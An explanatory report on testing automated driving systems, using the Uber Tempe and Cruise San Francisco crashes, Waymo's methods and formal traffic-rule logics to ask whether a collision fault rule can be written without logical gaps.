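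The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates the causes of accidents and does not assign blame. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) shows that the software had detected Herzberg long before she appeared on the video:

| Seconds before impact | What the software did |
| --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg about 350 feet away and classified her as a vehicle |
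| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switched between "other", "vehicle" and "bicycle", and predicted that she would stay still or travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Classified her as an unknown object partly in its lane and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle directly in its path, too late to steer around her, and held off braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |
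| 0 | Hit her at 39 mph |

The NTSB traced this to several of Uber's design decisions. The software did not include crossing outside a crosswalk among a pedestrian's possible goals. It could still have predicted Herzberg's path from her movements, but each time it reclassified her, it ignored her earlier positions and treated her as a new object.

Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms could make the vehicle brake violently for no reason. The delay also gave the operator time to take over. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow the vehicle gradually, even though hard braking would have made the impact less severe. Uber had also switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking, partly because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other.

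The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk management, Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's weak oversight among the contributing factors. It found that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding.

Volvo later simulated how its own braking system would have responded to 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. The system avoided the collision in 17 of them, usually because slowing the car gave her time to get past. In the other three, it reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph. Volvo assumed the sensors worked perfectly, so these results are probably somewhat optimistic.

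Arizona law requires pedestrians outside a crosswalk to yield to vehicles. Under a fault rule based only on the right of way, Herzberg would have been to blame once she entered the SUV's lane without yielding, about 1.5 seconds before the impact. The software had already been misclassifying her for about four seconds, and it then delayed braking. A tester using that rule would have discarded the scenario and the evidence of both failures. But Arizona also requires drivers to take due care to avoid hitting any pedestrian, so a tester whose rule covered both duties might have kept the scenario.

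The result of a test against a reference driver depends on when the replay starts. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver who left a bend 3.9 seconds before the impact could have stopped in time by braking within 1.9 seconds. But if the replay started when the software detected the emergency, the driver would have only 1.2 seconds before the impact. The Japanese model in Regulation 157 takes 1.15 seconds to start braking, so a driver that slow would have hit Herzberg at nearly full speed.

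Uber's earlier road tests had given little warning of such a crash. Its test vehicles had been in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves. In 33 of these, another vehicle had hit the test vehicle, and in none had a test vehicle hit a pedestrian. However, Uber's operators regularly saw people crossing outside crosswalks and were trained for it, so engineers could have included such pedestrians in their tests without waiting for a crash.

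### The San Francisco crash

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who ended up in front of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi then hit her and dragged her along the road. Cruise commissioned reports from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines their findings into a single timeline.

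The robotaxi and a Nissan were waiting side by side at a traffic light. After the light turned green, the pedestrian started to cross on the far side of the junction, against her signal. For 2.6 seconds she was in the robotaxi's lane, while the robotaxi sped up from 5.5 to 13.5 mph because its software predicted she would be out of the way in time. Koopman thinks speeding up may have broken a California rule that requires drivers to slow down for pedestrians in crosswalks. The pedestrian then stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

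| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
| --- | --- |
| −4.8 | The software's predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian point to a possible collision, but it doesn't consider one |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
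| 0.23 | Its front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It sets off again and drags her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph |
| 8.8 | It stops for good |

The robotaxi set off again because its software misclassified the collision as a side impact. Cruise had designed the vehicle to pull over out of traffic after such a collision. The pedestrian's legs were visible to a side camera throughout, but the software did not recognize them. The pullover could have continued for up to 100 feet, but the vehicle stopped early because the software detected a slipping wheel.

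A fault rule applied to the first impact, at −2.9 seconds, would have assigned fault to the Nissan's driver, or perhaps the pedestrian, and excluded the case. The robotaxi braked late and dragged the pedestrian after that impact. Exponent found that the robotaxi would not have touched her if it had started braking at −0.78 seconds, when she entered its lane.

A human driver might not have managed this. With the fuzzy model's reaction time of 0.75 seconds, a driver who first responded when she entered the lane would have started braking only 0.03 seconds before the impact. By this standard the robotaxi was not at fault for hitting her, although some drivers would have braked earlier, on seeing the Nissan hit someone in the next lane. The same reasoning does not excuse the dragging, because Exponent acknowledged that an alert driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on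 without checking what had happened.

A tester can find the second failure, the robotaxi setting off again, only if the simulation continues after the first contact. Adaptive stress testing ends a run at the first failure, and the benchmark by Distelzweig and colleagues ends a run at any collision. Neither would have shown the second failure, even if the tester had kept every collision regardless of fault.

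Exponent also concluded that the robotaxi could not have predicted the accident, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. Cruise staff called it unrealistic to expect the vehicle to track a pedestrian through such a collision. Koopman replies that a robotaxi will certainly meet events its designers didn't foresee, and has to respond reasonably to most of them. Cruise's objection is somewhat convincing for the first contact, since few engineers would have thought of this exact sequence, but much less so for the dragging, because the vehicle had detected a collision by then.

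On October 24, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because, it said, Cruise had failed to disclose the dragging at their meeting the morning after the crash. The company later recalled 950 vehicles. Koopman criticizes Cruise's early emphasis on the Nissan's driver because blaming that driver, even if deserved, didn't help anyone find out what to improve in the robotaxi.

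### Testing how a vehicle responds

Waymo aims to avoid causing collisions and to avoid those that other people's mistakes would otherwise cause. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) therefore covers every collision and minor contact its vehicles had around Phoenix, whoever was to blame. It also estimates what would have happened if safety drivers had not taken control. For each takeover, Waymo simulated its software from the vehicle's position and speed just before the driver intervened, and checked whether the simulated vehicle overlapped with another road user's recorded position.

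An overlap didn't always mean a collision, because a following car that kept to its recorded path could drive through a simulated vehicle that had slowed more than the real one. Waymo therefore simulated the other road users' responses where necessary, so the results depend partly on its models of other drivers.

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes a more systematic method. Waymo collects conflicts that someone else starts, aiming for a representative sample of those its vehicles might reasonably encounter where they operate. It then compares its software's response with that of NIEON, its model of an attentive driver. Waymo can therefore leave out a far-fetched attack because it is improbable, without deciding who is to blame. But the company selects the scenarios, builds the reference driver and runs the tests itself, so others have to trust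 its judgment of what is representative.

Testers can learn about a driving system from conflicts that another vehicle starts. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), a system called Universe had to respond to a vehicle turning right across its path. Universe hit that vehicle in 6 of 216 runs (2.8%) and failed the test.

Avoiding those six collisions would have required braking at 5.56 to 6.07 m/s², which was harder than in any run without a collision but within the test's limit of 7.06 m/s². Universe did not brake in any of the six, so stronger brakes would have made no difference, and an engineer would start by asking why the software failed to respond. If the turning vehicle was supposed to give way, a tester who filtered by right of way would have discarded all six runs.

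In 78% of the other 210 runs, the two vehicles passed within 3 meters of each other, which the assessment classes as assertive or aggressive. In many of the closest runs, the other vehicle had cleared the crossing point less than a second before Universe reached it. A tester who looked only at collisions would miss these close passes.

### The case against counting everything

If another driver runs into the back of a car that has stopped at a red light, no change to the stopped car's software is likely to help. An adversarial search can produce many such collisions, and they can crowd out the useful ones.

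Engineers who try to eliminate every collision may also make the vehicle too cautious. Suppose a car can respond in half a second and brake at 7 m/s². To stop for someone who steps out 10 m ahead, it must be travelling at about 32 km/h or less. If the person might step out only 2 m ahead, the limit falls to about 10 km/h. A car that obeyed this limit beside every occupied sidewalk would rarely hit a pedestrian, but few people would want to ride in it or drive behind it.

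Uber added its one-second delay partly to avoid this kind of overreaction. After the Tempe crash, it removed the delay and reported no increase in false alarms. However, it was then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, so the result is weak evidence of how the software would have behaved at 45 mph.

Supporters of counting every collision can reply that their method also penalizes overcaution. If a robotaxi brakes so unpredictably that other drivers keep hitting it from behind, those crashes count, whereas a fault filter would remove them. In a simulator, this works only if the traffic includes realistic drivers behind the tested vehicle. A search with a single attacker in front doesn't penalize unnecessary braking, and a vehicle that never moves will cause almost no collisions. Testers therefore also need to measure whether the vehicle completes its trips in a reasonable time.

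Koopman and Widen would still consider fault. They want automated vehicles to have fewer at-fault crashes than ordinary human drivers and also fewer crashes overall. Under their proposal, a company could leave a crash out of its at-fault count only if the vehicle's share of the blame was negligible, perhaps less than a few percent. In his later essay, Koopman suggests comparing the two figures over time. If at-fault crashes fell while total crashes stayed the same, the vehicles might just be shifting blame onto human drivers.

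### Scoring by harm reduction

Testers can also keep collisions that nobody could have avoided and measure how much harm the vehicle prevented. A simple score is the share of its kinetic energy that the vehicle loses before the impact:

$$R = 1 - \left(\frac{v_{\text{impact}}}{v_{\text{before}}}\right)^2$$

Here $v_{\text{before}}$ is the speed before the vehicle slows down and $v_{\text{impact}}$ is the speed at which it hits someone. A vehicle that doesn't slow at all scores 0, and one that stops in time scores 1. The table applies this to the crashes in Tempe, San Francisco and Santa Monica:

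| Case | Speed before | Speed at impact | Energy removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tempe, actual crash | 44 mph | 39 mph | 21% |
| Tempe, if the software had braked without the delay | 44 mph | About 23 mph | About 73% |
| San Francisco, first contact with the robotaxi | 19.1 mph | 18.6 mph | 5% |
| Santa Monica, according to Waymo | 17 mph | Under 6 mph | Over 87% |
| Santa Monica, Waymo's model of an attentive driver | 17 mph | 14 mph | 32% |

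The second row is a rough estimate. The SUV was about 22 m from the point of impact when its software recognized the emergency. The estimate assumes that it then braked at up to 7 m/s², with the braking building up at the faster rate that Uber allowed after the crash. Under the limit in force at the time of the crash, braking built up so slowly that the SUV would still have hit Herzberg at about 35 mph. Even the 21% in the first row was luck, because the SUV was slowing down for a planned right turn.

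If a tester records only whether there was a collision, the first two rows look the same. Uber's decision not to brake when braking could only soften an impact would then have no effect on the results, although an impact at 23 mph is much less likely to kill a pedestrian than one at 39 mph. After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it would brake in such cases.

Kinetic energy is only a rough guide to injury, which also depends on who the vehicle hits and how. In its collision avoidance tests, Waymo counts collisions likely to cause injury as well as collisions of any kind. Regulation 157 also calls for the system to soften collisions that the model driver could not have prevented.

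The score $R$ is undefined for a stopped car, which has no energy to lose. A tester could instead subtract the harm expected with a reference driver from the harm in the actual run. For a stopped car hit from behind, the difference would be close to zero, so the collision would fall to the bottom of the list without anyone discarding it. In Santa Monica the difference would be negative, because by Waymo's figures its vehicle did better than the attentive driver.

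This requires a second simulation for each collision, and it brings back the dispute about how a competent driver behaves. But a mistake in the reference driver matters less here than under a yes-or-no fault rule, because it moves a collision up or down the list and engineers can still look at it.

A harm score based only on the first contact would miss the injuries from the dragging in San Francisco, so the simulation would have to continue until everyone had come to rest. Total harm can also fall while harm to one group rises. Koopman and Widen imagine automated vehicles that halve road deaths but double the number of pedestrians killed. They doubt that the public would accept this, so they want separate limits on the risk to particular groups as well as a reduction in total harm.

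## Can a fault rule be written without logical gaps?

Scoring harm lets a tester rank collisions after a search has finished. If the search itself is to ignore other people's mistakes, the tester has to build fault into the definition of failure. The unrestricted goal is that the ego vehicle never collides, or $\Box\neg C$, where $C$ means that a collision is happening. The restricted goal is

$$\Box\,\neg(C \wedge F)$$

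where $F$ means that the collision is the ego vehicle's fault. A computer can check $C$ by comparing positions. To check $F$, it needs a fault rule that gives the right answer for every trajectory the simulator can produce.

### The cost of a wrong label

If a fault rule labels a collision "not at fault" when the vehicle was to blame, the search gets no reward for finding that collision, nobody looks at it, and the defect stays in the software. The opposite mistake does much less harm, because an engineer who watches the run will see, for example, a pedestrian walking into a stopped car, and move on.

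If a review takes half an hour and a missed defect eventually adds 100 hours of work, leaving aside any injuries, a review is worthwhile whenever the chance of finding a defect is above 0.5/100, or 0.5%. A tester should therefore exclude a collision only if the rule is very reliable for collisions of that kind.

False alarms are still a problem, since an engineer who watches a thousand blameless collisions will start to skim. And wrongly excluding one collision may do no harm if the same defect causes others that the rule keeps. But a logical gap can exclude every collision of a certain kind, and then more searching won't help.

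### Irrelevant rule-breaking

An obvious first attempt at a fault rule is "if everyone else obeys the traffic rules, the ego vehicle must not collide." With $O$ for "all other road users are obeying the rules", this becomes

$$\Box O \rightarrow \Box\neg C$$

In logic, an if-then statement is false only when the "if" part is true and the "then" part is false. Once anyone has broken any rule, $\Box O$ is false, so the whole statement is true whatever the ego vehicle does. For example, the ego vehicle might drive into the back of a car waiting at a red light while, two streets away, a cyclist rides without lights. A program that checks the statement would pass the run, even though the cyclist has nothing to do with the collision.

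This would happen often. If a run contains 30 other road users and each has an independent 5% chance of breaking some rule, the chance that they all obey is $0.95^{30}$, or about 21%. In the other 79% of runs, the ego vehicle would pass even if it caused a collision.

Rule-breaking is common outside simulators too. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (Jian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) monitored 20 automated driving systems at a Chinese competition, in scenarios designed to provoke violations. Of these systems, 85% crossed lane markings illegally and more than half failed to yield to someone with priority. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) applied a safe-distance rule to recordings of American drivers, who violated it by around 10% on average.

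The ego vehicle can even cause the violation that excuses it. If it cuts in 5 m ahead of a truck, the truck is immediately following more closely than the law allows. This makes $\Box O$ false, so the ego vehicle can no longer fail. Planning software trained to satisfy the statement could learn to do this.

One repair is to count only violations by the other party in the collision. This excludes the cyclist's violation, but the other party may also have broken an irrelevant rule, for example by driving 1 km/h over the limit. Counting only serious violations doesn't fix this, because the ego vehicle could hit a drunk driver's car while it is stopped at a red light. The tester wants to excuse the ego vehicle only if the other party's violation caused the collision, but the rule was supposed to make judging causation unnecessary.

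Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) avoids this problem by listing the ego vehicle's own duties, which mostly apply whether or not other people obey the rules. Violations irrelevant to the collision can then count against the ego vehicle instead of excusing it, which is at least the less harmful error. Suppose the ego vehicle is following the car ahead too closely and not braking as it should when a third car runs a stop sign and hits the ego vehicle's side. Read literally, the definition of responsibility from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues makes the ego vehicle responsible, because it doesn't require the breach to have contributed to the collision.

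### What one trajectory can't show

Whether a mistake led to a collision depends on what would have happened without it. Suppose an oncoming car turns left across the ego vehicle's path, the ego vehicle keeps its speed, and they collide. If the simulator moves the turning car along a fixed path, that car might have cleared the junction in time if the ego vehicle had slowed down. If the turning car is an adversary that adjusts its speed to hit the ego vehicle, it would have slowed down too, and they might have collided anyway. Both versions of the turning car can produce the same trajectory.

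No formula applied to the trajectory alone can determine whether a collision was avoidable, because it gives identical trajectories the same label even when only one of the collisions was avoidable. The fault rule also needs a model of how everyone would have behaved if the ego vehicle had acted differently.

Counterfactual replay gets this information by running the simulator again, but some logics can also express it. *Formal methods to comply with rules of the road in autonomous driving* (Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues, 2023) lists computation tree logic among the languages engineers use. Its formulas describe a branching tree of possible futures, so one can write "from here, the vehicle could still have avoided a collision." But to supply the tree, someone has to decide how the turning driver would have reacted. RSS uses a fixed assumption that the offender keeps its present acceleration,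 so the rule always gives an answer, although it will sometimes be wrong about what the driver would have done.

Phan-Minh, Cai and Murray (2019) make this dependence explicit in *Towards Assume-Guarantee Profiles for Autonomous Vehicles*. In their framework, each vehicle consults an oracle, an idealized predictor of whether a proposed action would satisfy properties such as safety and lawfulness. They acknowledge that many decision problems in autonomous driving are very hard to compute, but expect future technology to approximate the oracle well enough. The difficulty is less of an obstacle in simulated testing than on the road, because a simulator can predict its own traffic by running the simulation forward.

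### Assumptions that depend on each other

A driver can pass a side road at 50 km/h because she may assume that drivers waiting there will give way. They can pull out into a large gap because they may assume that she isn't doing 150 km/h. What each driver must do depends on what they may assume about the other, which in turn depends on what the other must do.

German courts have made some of these assumptions explicit. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) collects 20 rules from court decisions about solid white lines. Under one rule, a pedestrian crossing a road with such a line between its lanes may trust that no vehicle is coming from the left in the oncoming lane.

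Badly written assumptions can excuse every driver in a collision. Suppose two cars reach a four-way stop, and the rule for each driver is "stop if the other driver stops." If both drive straight through and collide, neither has broken the rule, because the other driver didn't stop. In symbols, if $a$ means the first driver stops and $b$ means the second driver stops, $(b \rightarrow a) \wedge (a \rightarrow b)$ is true when $a$ and $b$ are both false.

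Engineers use assume-guarantee contracts to make such dependencies precise. A contract is a pair $(A, G)$, where $A$ is what a vehicle may assume about its surroundings and $G$ is what it guarantees in return. Phan-Minh and colleagues call a group of road users compatible if

$$G_j \subseteq A_i \quad \text{for every two road users } i \text{ and } j$$

In other words, $i$ is prepared for anything $j$ might do while keeping its guarantee. An action is blameworthy if a road user breaks its guarantee and thereby causes someone else's assumptions to fail, with an unwanted result. This definition depends on causation, so contracts don't remove the need to decide what caused a collision.

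Two carefully designed vehicles can easily be incompatible. Suppose one manufacturer guarantees that its cars brake at no more than 10 m/s², while another assumes that nobody brakes harder than 8 m/s². A car from the second manufacturer follows one from the first, both at 20 m/s. It keeps the 56.5 m that RSS requires under its manufacturer's assumption, with a one-second response time and the other values used earlier. If the leader brakes at 9 m/s², the follower needs about 59.3 m in the worst case, so it can hit the leader even though both cars behaved as designed. This is one reason to have regulators set these values.

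Compatible contracts can still be circular, as at the four-way stop. The usual remedy is to divide the run into short steps and require each driver to keep their guarantee at every step, provided the others kept theirs at all earlier steps. Nobody has an excuse at the first step. If a collision is impossible while everyone keeps their guarantees, then someone must have broken one before any collision, and whoever did so first had no excuse. If both drivers at the four-way stop cross their lines at the same step, both are at fault.

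But if one driver crosses a fifth of a second before the other, only the first is at fault, which seems wrong. The induction in the RSS proof also moves forward in time from a safe start, but under RSS a driver who fails to respond properly is responsible even if another driver failed first.

In testing, it matters whether a scenario starts from a safe state. If a tester starts one car 10 m behind another at highway speed, both can comply with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) from the start and still collide when the leader brakes. Neither car is responsible, because the fault lies in a scenario that started them too close together.

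Drivers who know each other's priorities may also fail to coordinate. In one of Phan-Minh and colleagues' examples, debris blocks a car's lane. The driver can wait or pass through the oncoming lane, where another car can keep its speed or accelerate. There are two outcomes from which neither driver would gain by changing course alone:

- The blocked car passes and the oncoming car keeps its speed.
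- The blocked car waits and the oncoming car accelerates.

If each driver aims for the outcome they prefer, the blocked car passes, the oncoming car accelerates, and they collide. Both drivers have kept their guarantee not to do anything that makes a collision inevitable, because neither action would have done so alone. Phan-Minh and colleagues suggest that the cars communicate or follow a common convention. Without a convention, the researchers think drivers should be cautious because they could crash.

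### Collisions with two culprits or none

People often assume that if the other driver was at fault, the ego vehicle wasn't. This fails when the ego vehicle and another car move from opposite outer lanes of a three-lane highway into the empty middle lane at the same time and collide. The other driver's mistake doesn't excuse the ego vehicle, because both should have made sure that the lane would stay clear. A rule that examines each driver's conduct separately, as RSS does, can find both at fault.

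It is harder to write a fault rule that covers collisions in which no one is at fault. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a car following another at the same speed and a safe distance. The car in front blocks its view of a stationary car further ahead, then swerves around the stationary car at the last moment. The following car can't swerve because there is a car beside it, so it hits the stationary car.

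Suppose the cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), and the follower takes half a second to respond, without accelerating in the meantime. If the RSS braking values are 8 m/s² for the follower and 10 m/s² for the leader, the safe distance is about 26 m. If the leader is 5 m long and swerves when it is 5 m from the stationary car, a follower at the safe distance is about 36 m from that car. Even if the follower brakes at 10 m/s² after half a second, it hits the stationary car at about 22 m/s.

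The follower could have avoided the collision by always leaving enough room to stop for a stationary car. At 30 m/s, braking at 10 m/s² takes 45 m even without a response time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this requirement because highway drivers commonly keep much shorter distances. RSS lets the follower assume that the leader is responding properly to whatever is in front of it, so the follower is not responsible. The leader did break a rule, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues doubt that one can blame it for a crash between two other cars. They conclude that no one is clearly responsible.

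They still prove that no collision can happen if everyone complies, even when some road users can't see each other. The proof is by induction on distance. If a third car hides two cars from each other, it is closer to each of them than they are to each other. By the induction assumption, it already behaves properly toward both, so the hidden cars can behave as if they could see each other. Any collision therefore means that someone broke a rule beforehand, but not necessarily one of the cars that collided.

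A rule based only on whether the ego vehicle was responsible would exclude the follower's collision. That could hide a defect, such as the follower failing to slow down when the leader's brake lights come on. The driver models in UN Regulation 157 can be used to decide this case, because they cover a car that changes lanes and reveals a slower one. A tester using RSS could add a third label, "nobody", and keep the collisions with that label for review.

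Drivers can also collide because they predict different things. Phan-Minh and colleagues describe two cars approaching a yellow light. The first wrongly predicts that the light is about to turn red and slows down. The second correctly predicts that the light will stay yellow, expects the first car to keep going, and drives on. They collide, although each chose the best action given its prediction. A fault rule has to specify whether it judges cars by the facts or by what they perceived and predicted. *Safety of the Intended Driving Behavior Using Rulebooks* (Collin, Bilka and colleagues, 2021) recommends using what an outside observer could see. This prevents a car's faulty perception from excusing it, but an observer with a full view of the road would also see the car hidden behind the leader.

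### Writing a traffic rule in temporal logic

All of these problems would arise even if traffic rules were exact. Real ones also have exceptions, conflict with each other and contain vague words. Engineers often write them in temporal logic, which has operators for "eventually" and "until" as well as "always". Mehdipour and colleagues give this example:

$$\Box\big(p \rightarrow (s \;\mathcal{U}\; w)\big)$$

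Here $p$ means that a pedestrian is on the road, $s$ that the ego vehicle is slowing down, and $w$ that the pedestrian is on the sidewalk. $\mathcal{U}$ stands for "until". The formula requires that whenever a pedestrian is on the road, the vehicle slows down until the pedestrian reaches the sidewalk. To check it, a computer goes through the trajectory and finds every moment when $p$ is true. From each one, it looks ahead for a moment when $w$ is true and checks that $s$ stays true until then.

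Taken literally, this would be a poor fault rule:

- A car that has stopped for the pedestrian is no longer slowing down, so it violates the rule by waiting for her. Redefining $s$ as "slowing down or stopped" solves this.
- The usual definition of "until" requires $w$ to become true eventually. If the pedestrian sits down in the road and the run ends, the car has violated the rule whatever it did. A weaker version of "until" solves this.
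- The rule requires nothing while the pedestrian is still at the curb, which is when the car in scenario 2 of the crosswalk study should have slowed down.

An engineer reviewing the collisions the rule keeps would soon notice the false alarms in the stopped-car and seated-pedestrian cases, but not the missing duty at the curb, because the rule excludes the collisions that would reveal it.

Other versions of temporal logic can express deadlines, such as coming to a complete stop within 5 seconds.

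Some researchers think traffic rules are well suited to formal logic. *Correct by Design Coordination of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2022) writes them in the form "always, if this condition holds, then that one holds at the next step," and argues that they avoid conditions drivers would have to judge subjectively. According to *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law* (2021), traffic rules are far easier to formalize than the rules in any other field of law.

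There is good evidence that a fault rule can be written without logical gaps when the driving rules behind it are concrete. *A Systematic Framework to Identify Violations of Scenario-dependent Driving Rules* (2021) formalized 28 real rules about crosswalks, traffic lights, stop signs and intersections and compared them with the code of two open-source driving systems, Autoware and Baidu's Apollo. It found 19 real violations, seven of which could lead to a severe risk of hitting a pedestrian or blocking traffic. But many disputes about fault depend on drivers' general duty of "due care and attention".

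### Vague words

German traffic regulations require a driver to keep far enough from the vehicle ahead, "generally", to be able to stop behind it even if it brakes suddenly, but they don't give a distance. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* used a US rule of thumb of staying three seconds behind. At 20 m/s this gives 60 m, compared with 34.1 m under RSS with a response time of 0.3 seconds. Whether a car following at 45 m counts as obeying the law therefore depends on which formula is used.

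The word "generally" is harder to replace with a number. A contribution to *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) uses two versions of the rule to handle exceptions, such as vehicles in a convoy, which need not keep the normal distance. The strict version requires the full distance of every vehicle outside a convoy, even if another exception might apply, so a car that satisfies it has certainly complied. The lenient version applies only where the distance rule clearly holds, perhaps in steady traffic on an open highway, so a car that breaks it has certainly violated the rule.

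If a car meets the lenient version but not the demanding one, the case remains undecided, and the tester can send the collision to an engineer. The word is still vague, but the rule no longer requires a guess about borderline collisions.

### When rules conflict

Collin and colleagues consider most traffic laws imprecise and point out that some conflict. They use a rulebook, a method that Censi and colleagues introduced in 2019. A rulebook ranks rules by importance and measures how badly a trajectory violates each one. To compare two trajectories, a computer starts with the most important rule. If one trajectory violates it less, that trajectory is better. If they violate it equally, the computer moves on to the next rule. The ranking of rules can be incomplete, in which case some trajectories can't be ranked against each other.

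In their example, a parked car partly blocks the lane, and the law prohibits crossing the center line. The rulebook has three rules: keep clear of other objects, stay in the lane, and reach the destination without delay. The ego vehicle has three options, which the rulebook ranks differently depending on the width of the lane:

| Option | Wide lane | Narrow lane |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop behind the parked car | Second | Best |
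| Drive straight on and pass too close | Worst | Worst |
| Move left around the parked car | Best | Second, because it crosses the line |

Collin and colleagues point out that, under the rules as written, the vehicle's best option in the narrow lane is to wait behind the parked car forever. They say designers who don't like this should change the rules, for example by allowing less clearance at low speed. Phan-Minh and colleagues rank avoiding deadlock above obeying the law, so their vehicle may cross the line if it can do so safely. If it then collides with someone, the two rankings could lead to opposite conclusions about whether it should have been there.

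A rulebook also doesn't determine fault by itself. If a pedestrian walks into a stopped vehicle, the vehicle's trajectory violates the most important rule, even though the vehicle did nothing. A tester could blame the vehicle only if a better trajectory was available, and whether one was available again depends on what the pedestrian would have done. Phan-Minh and colleagues make the related criticism that rulebooks contain no explicit assumptions about how other road users behave.

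### Rules with exceptions

A ranking can settle a conflict between two rules, but many exceptions apply only in particular circumstances. *An ontology-based approach to relax traffic regulation for autonomous vehicle assistance* (2012) gives two examples. In one, the vehicle can't legally overtake because its lane lies between a continuous line and a sidewalk. In the other, the car ahead has stopped just before a roundabout, probably because of an engine problem. Human drivers bend the rules in such situations every day, but an automated vehicle that never does could get stuck.

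Ordinary logic handles exceptions poorly. If the rules are "never cross a solid line" and "you may cross it to pass a broken-down car", a vehicle passing a broken-down car both may and may not cross. In ordinary logic, any conclusion follows from a contradiction, including that the vehicle is at fault for every collision in the simulator. Rule writers can add the exception to the first rule, but they then have to rewrite that rule for every new exception.

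In defeasible logic, a rule holds unless a stronger rule defeats it:

- $r_1$: solid line $\Rightarrow$ must not cross
- $r_2$: broken-down car ahead and oncoming lane clear $\Rightarrow$ may cross
- $r_2 > r_1$

If the computer's only input is that there is a solid line, it concludes that the vehicle must not cross. When the broken-down car and the clear lane are added, it withdraws that conclusion. Ordinary logic can't do this, because a new fact never removes an earlier conclusion. According to *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022), Bhuiyan used a defeasible system, which can withdraw conclusions in this way, for the overtaking rules of Queensland, Australia, and tested it on simulated overtaking maneuvers that experts had interpreted.

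The wording of exceptions still matters. If the list leaves out broken-down cars, a vehicle that sensibly goes around one counts as at fault, but an engineer can correct this. If someone writes "stationary car" instead of "broken-down car", the exception also covers a line of cars at a red light. A vehicle that passes the line on the wrong side of the road and hits someone coming out of a driveway could then count as not at fault.

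Prakken, in *On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law*, examines Dutch traffic law for the features that usually make law hard to formalize: exceptions, conflicts between rules, vagueness, changes in the rules, and the need for common sense. Defeasible logic helps with exceptions and conflicts. It doesn't define vague words like "generally", and it can't be used to infer that a car with its hood up has probably broken down unless someone has written a rule for that. One approach Prakken considers, according to *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road*, is a system that guarantees compliance. To build one, someone would first have to decide what each vague rule requires.

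### Translating the law with language models

Formalizing traffic rules by hand is slow. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) found no comprehensive set of formalized traffic rules in the literature. Researchers have since used language models to translate the rules. *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025) describes an early system, TR2MTL, which used GPT-4 to translate German and international traffic rules into temporal logic with about 73% accuracy.

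Zin and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to translate their 20 German rules into Prolog, a programming language based on logic. Their four-stage prompt had the model identify who may do what under which conditions, describe the road scene, map it to logic, and produce the code. With this prompt, the model translated 15 rules correctly. It got 12 right with a simpler prompt that included 19 worked examples, and 11 with the simpler prompt when the rules were rewritten in a controlled form of English. With so few rules, this is only weak evidence that the four-stage prompt is better.

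If a verdict on a collision depends on three rules and each translation has an independent 75% chance of being correct, all three are correct only 42% of the time. The errors also affect matters that are important for fault:

- **Causal links.** One rule prohibits overtaking when the lane is so narrow that the driver would have to cross the solid line. No prompt captured the connection between the narrow lane and the prohibition.
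- **Assumptions about others.** No prompt correctly translated the rule about what a pedestrian may trust.
- **Time.** The model tended to turn rules like "stop until the light turns green" into permanent prohibitions.
- **Precedence.** It handled many exceptions that began with "unless", but didn't consistently establish which of two conflicting rules should win.
- **Vague words.** It often produced a condition called "safe distance" without a number.

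Jian and colleagues used a small model, Qwen3-8B, to derive driving requirements from 310 provisions of Chinese traffic law. They first labeled each provision with the road features it applies to, so the system could find those relevant to a scenario. Across 896 combinations of features, the derived requirements scored 0.73 out of 1 for things a driver must do and 0.77 for things a driver must not do. The same model scored 0.23 and 0.15 when asked directly.

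The scores measure how many words a requirement shares with a handwritten answer, so a requirement with one wrong number could still score well. The system also retrieves a provision only if the scenario has every feature on the provision's label, so one unnecessary feature on the label can make the system miss a provision that should apply. If the missing provision contains a duty of the ego vehicle, the fault rule will excuse a violation of that duty.

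Much stronger models than GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-8B are now available, and they would probably make fewer mistakes about causal links, time and precedence. But if a law doesn't specify a following distance, even a perfect translation won't supply one. Someone has to choose the distance, and if a model fills it in without flagging it, the tester doesn't get to make that choice.

### What would settle the question

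A fault rule that blames the vehicle for every collision has no logical gaps. It is harder to write one that excuses some collisions without hiding defects. RSS comes close for two cars in a single lane, with a computer-checked proof and assumptions that anyone can inspect. A rule for city streets would need a similar proof covering every trajectory the simulator can produce, including runs that start in a dangerous situation and collisions between cars that couldn't see each other. The rule would have to label each collision "at fault", "not at fault" or "undecided", and a violation unrelated to the collision must never change the label.

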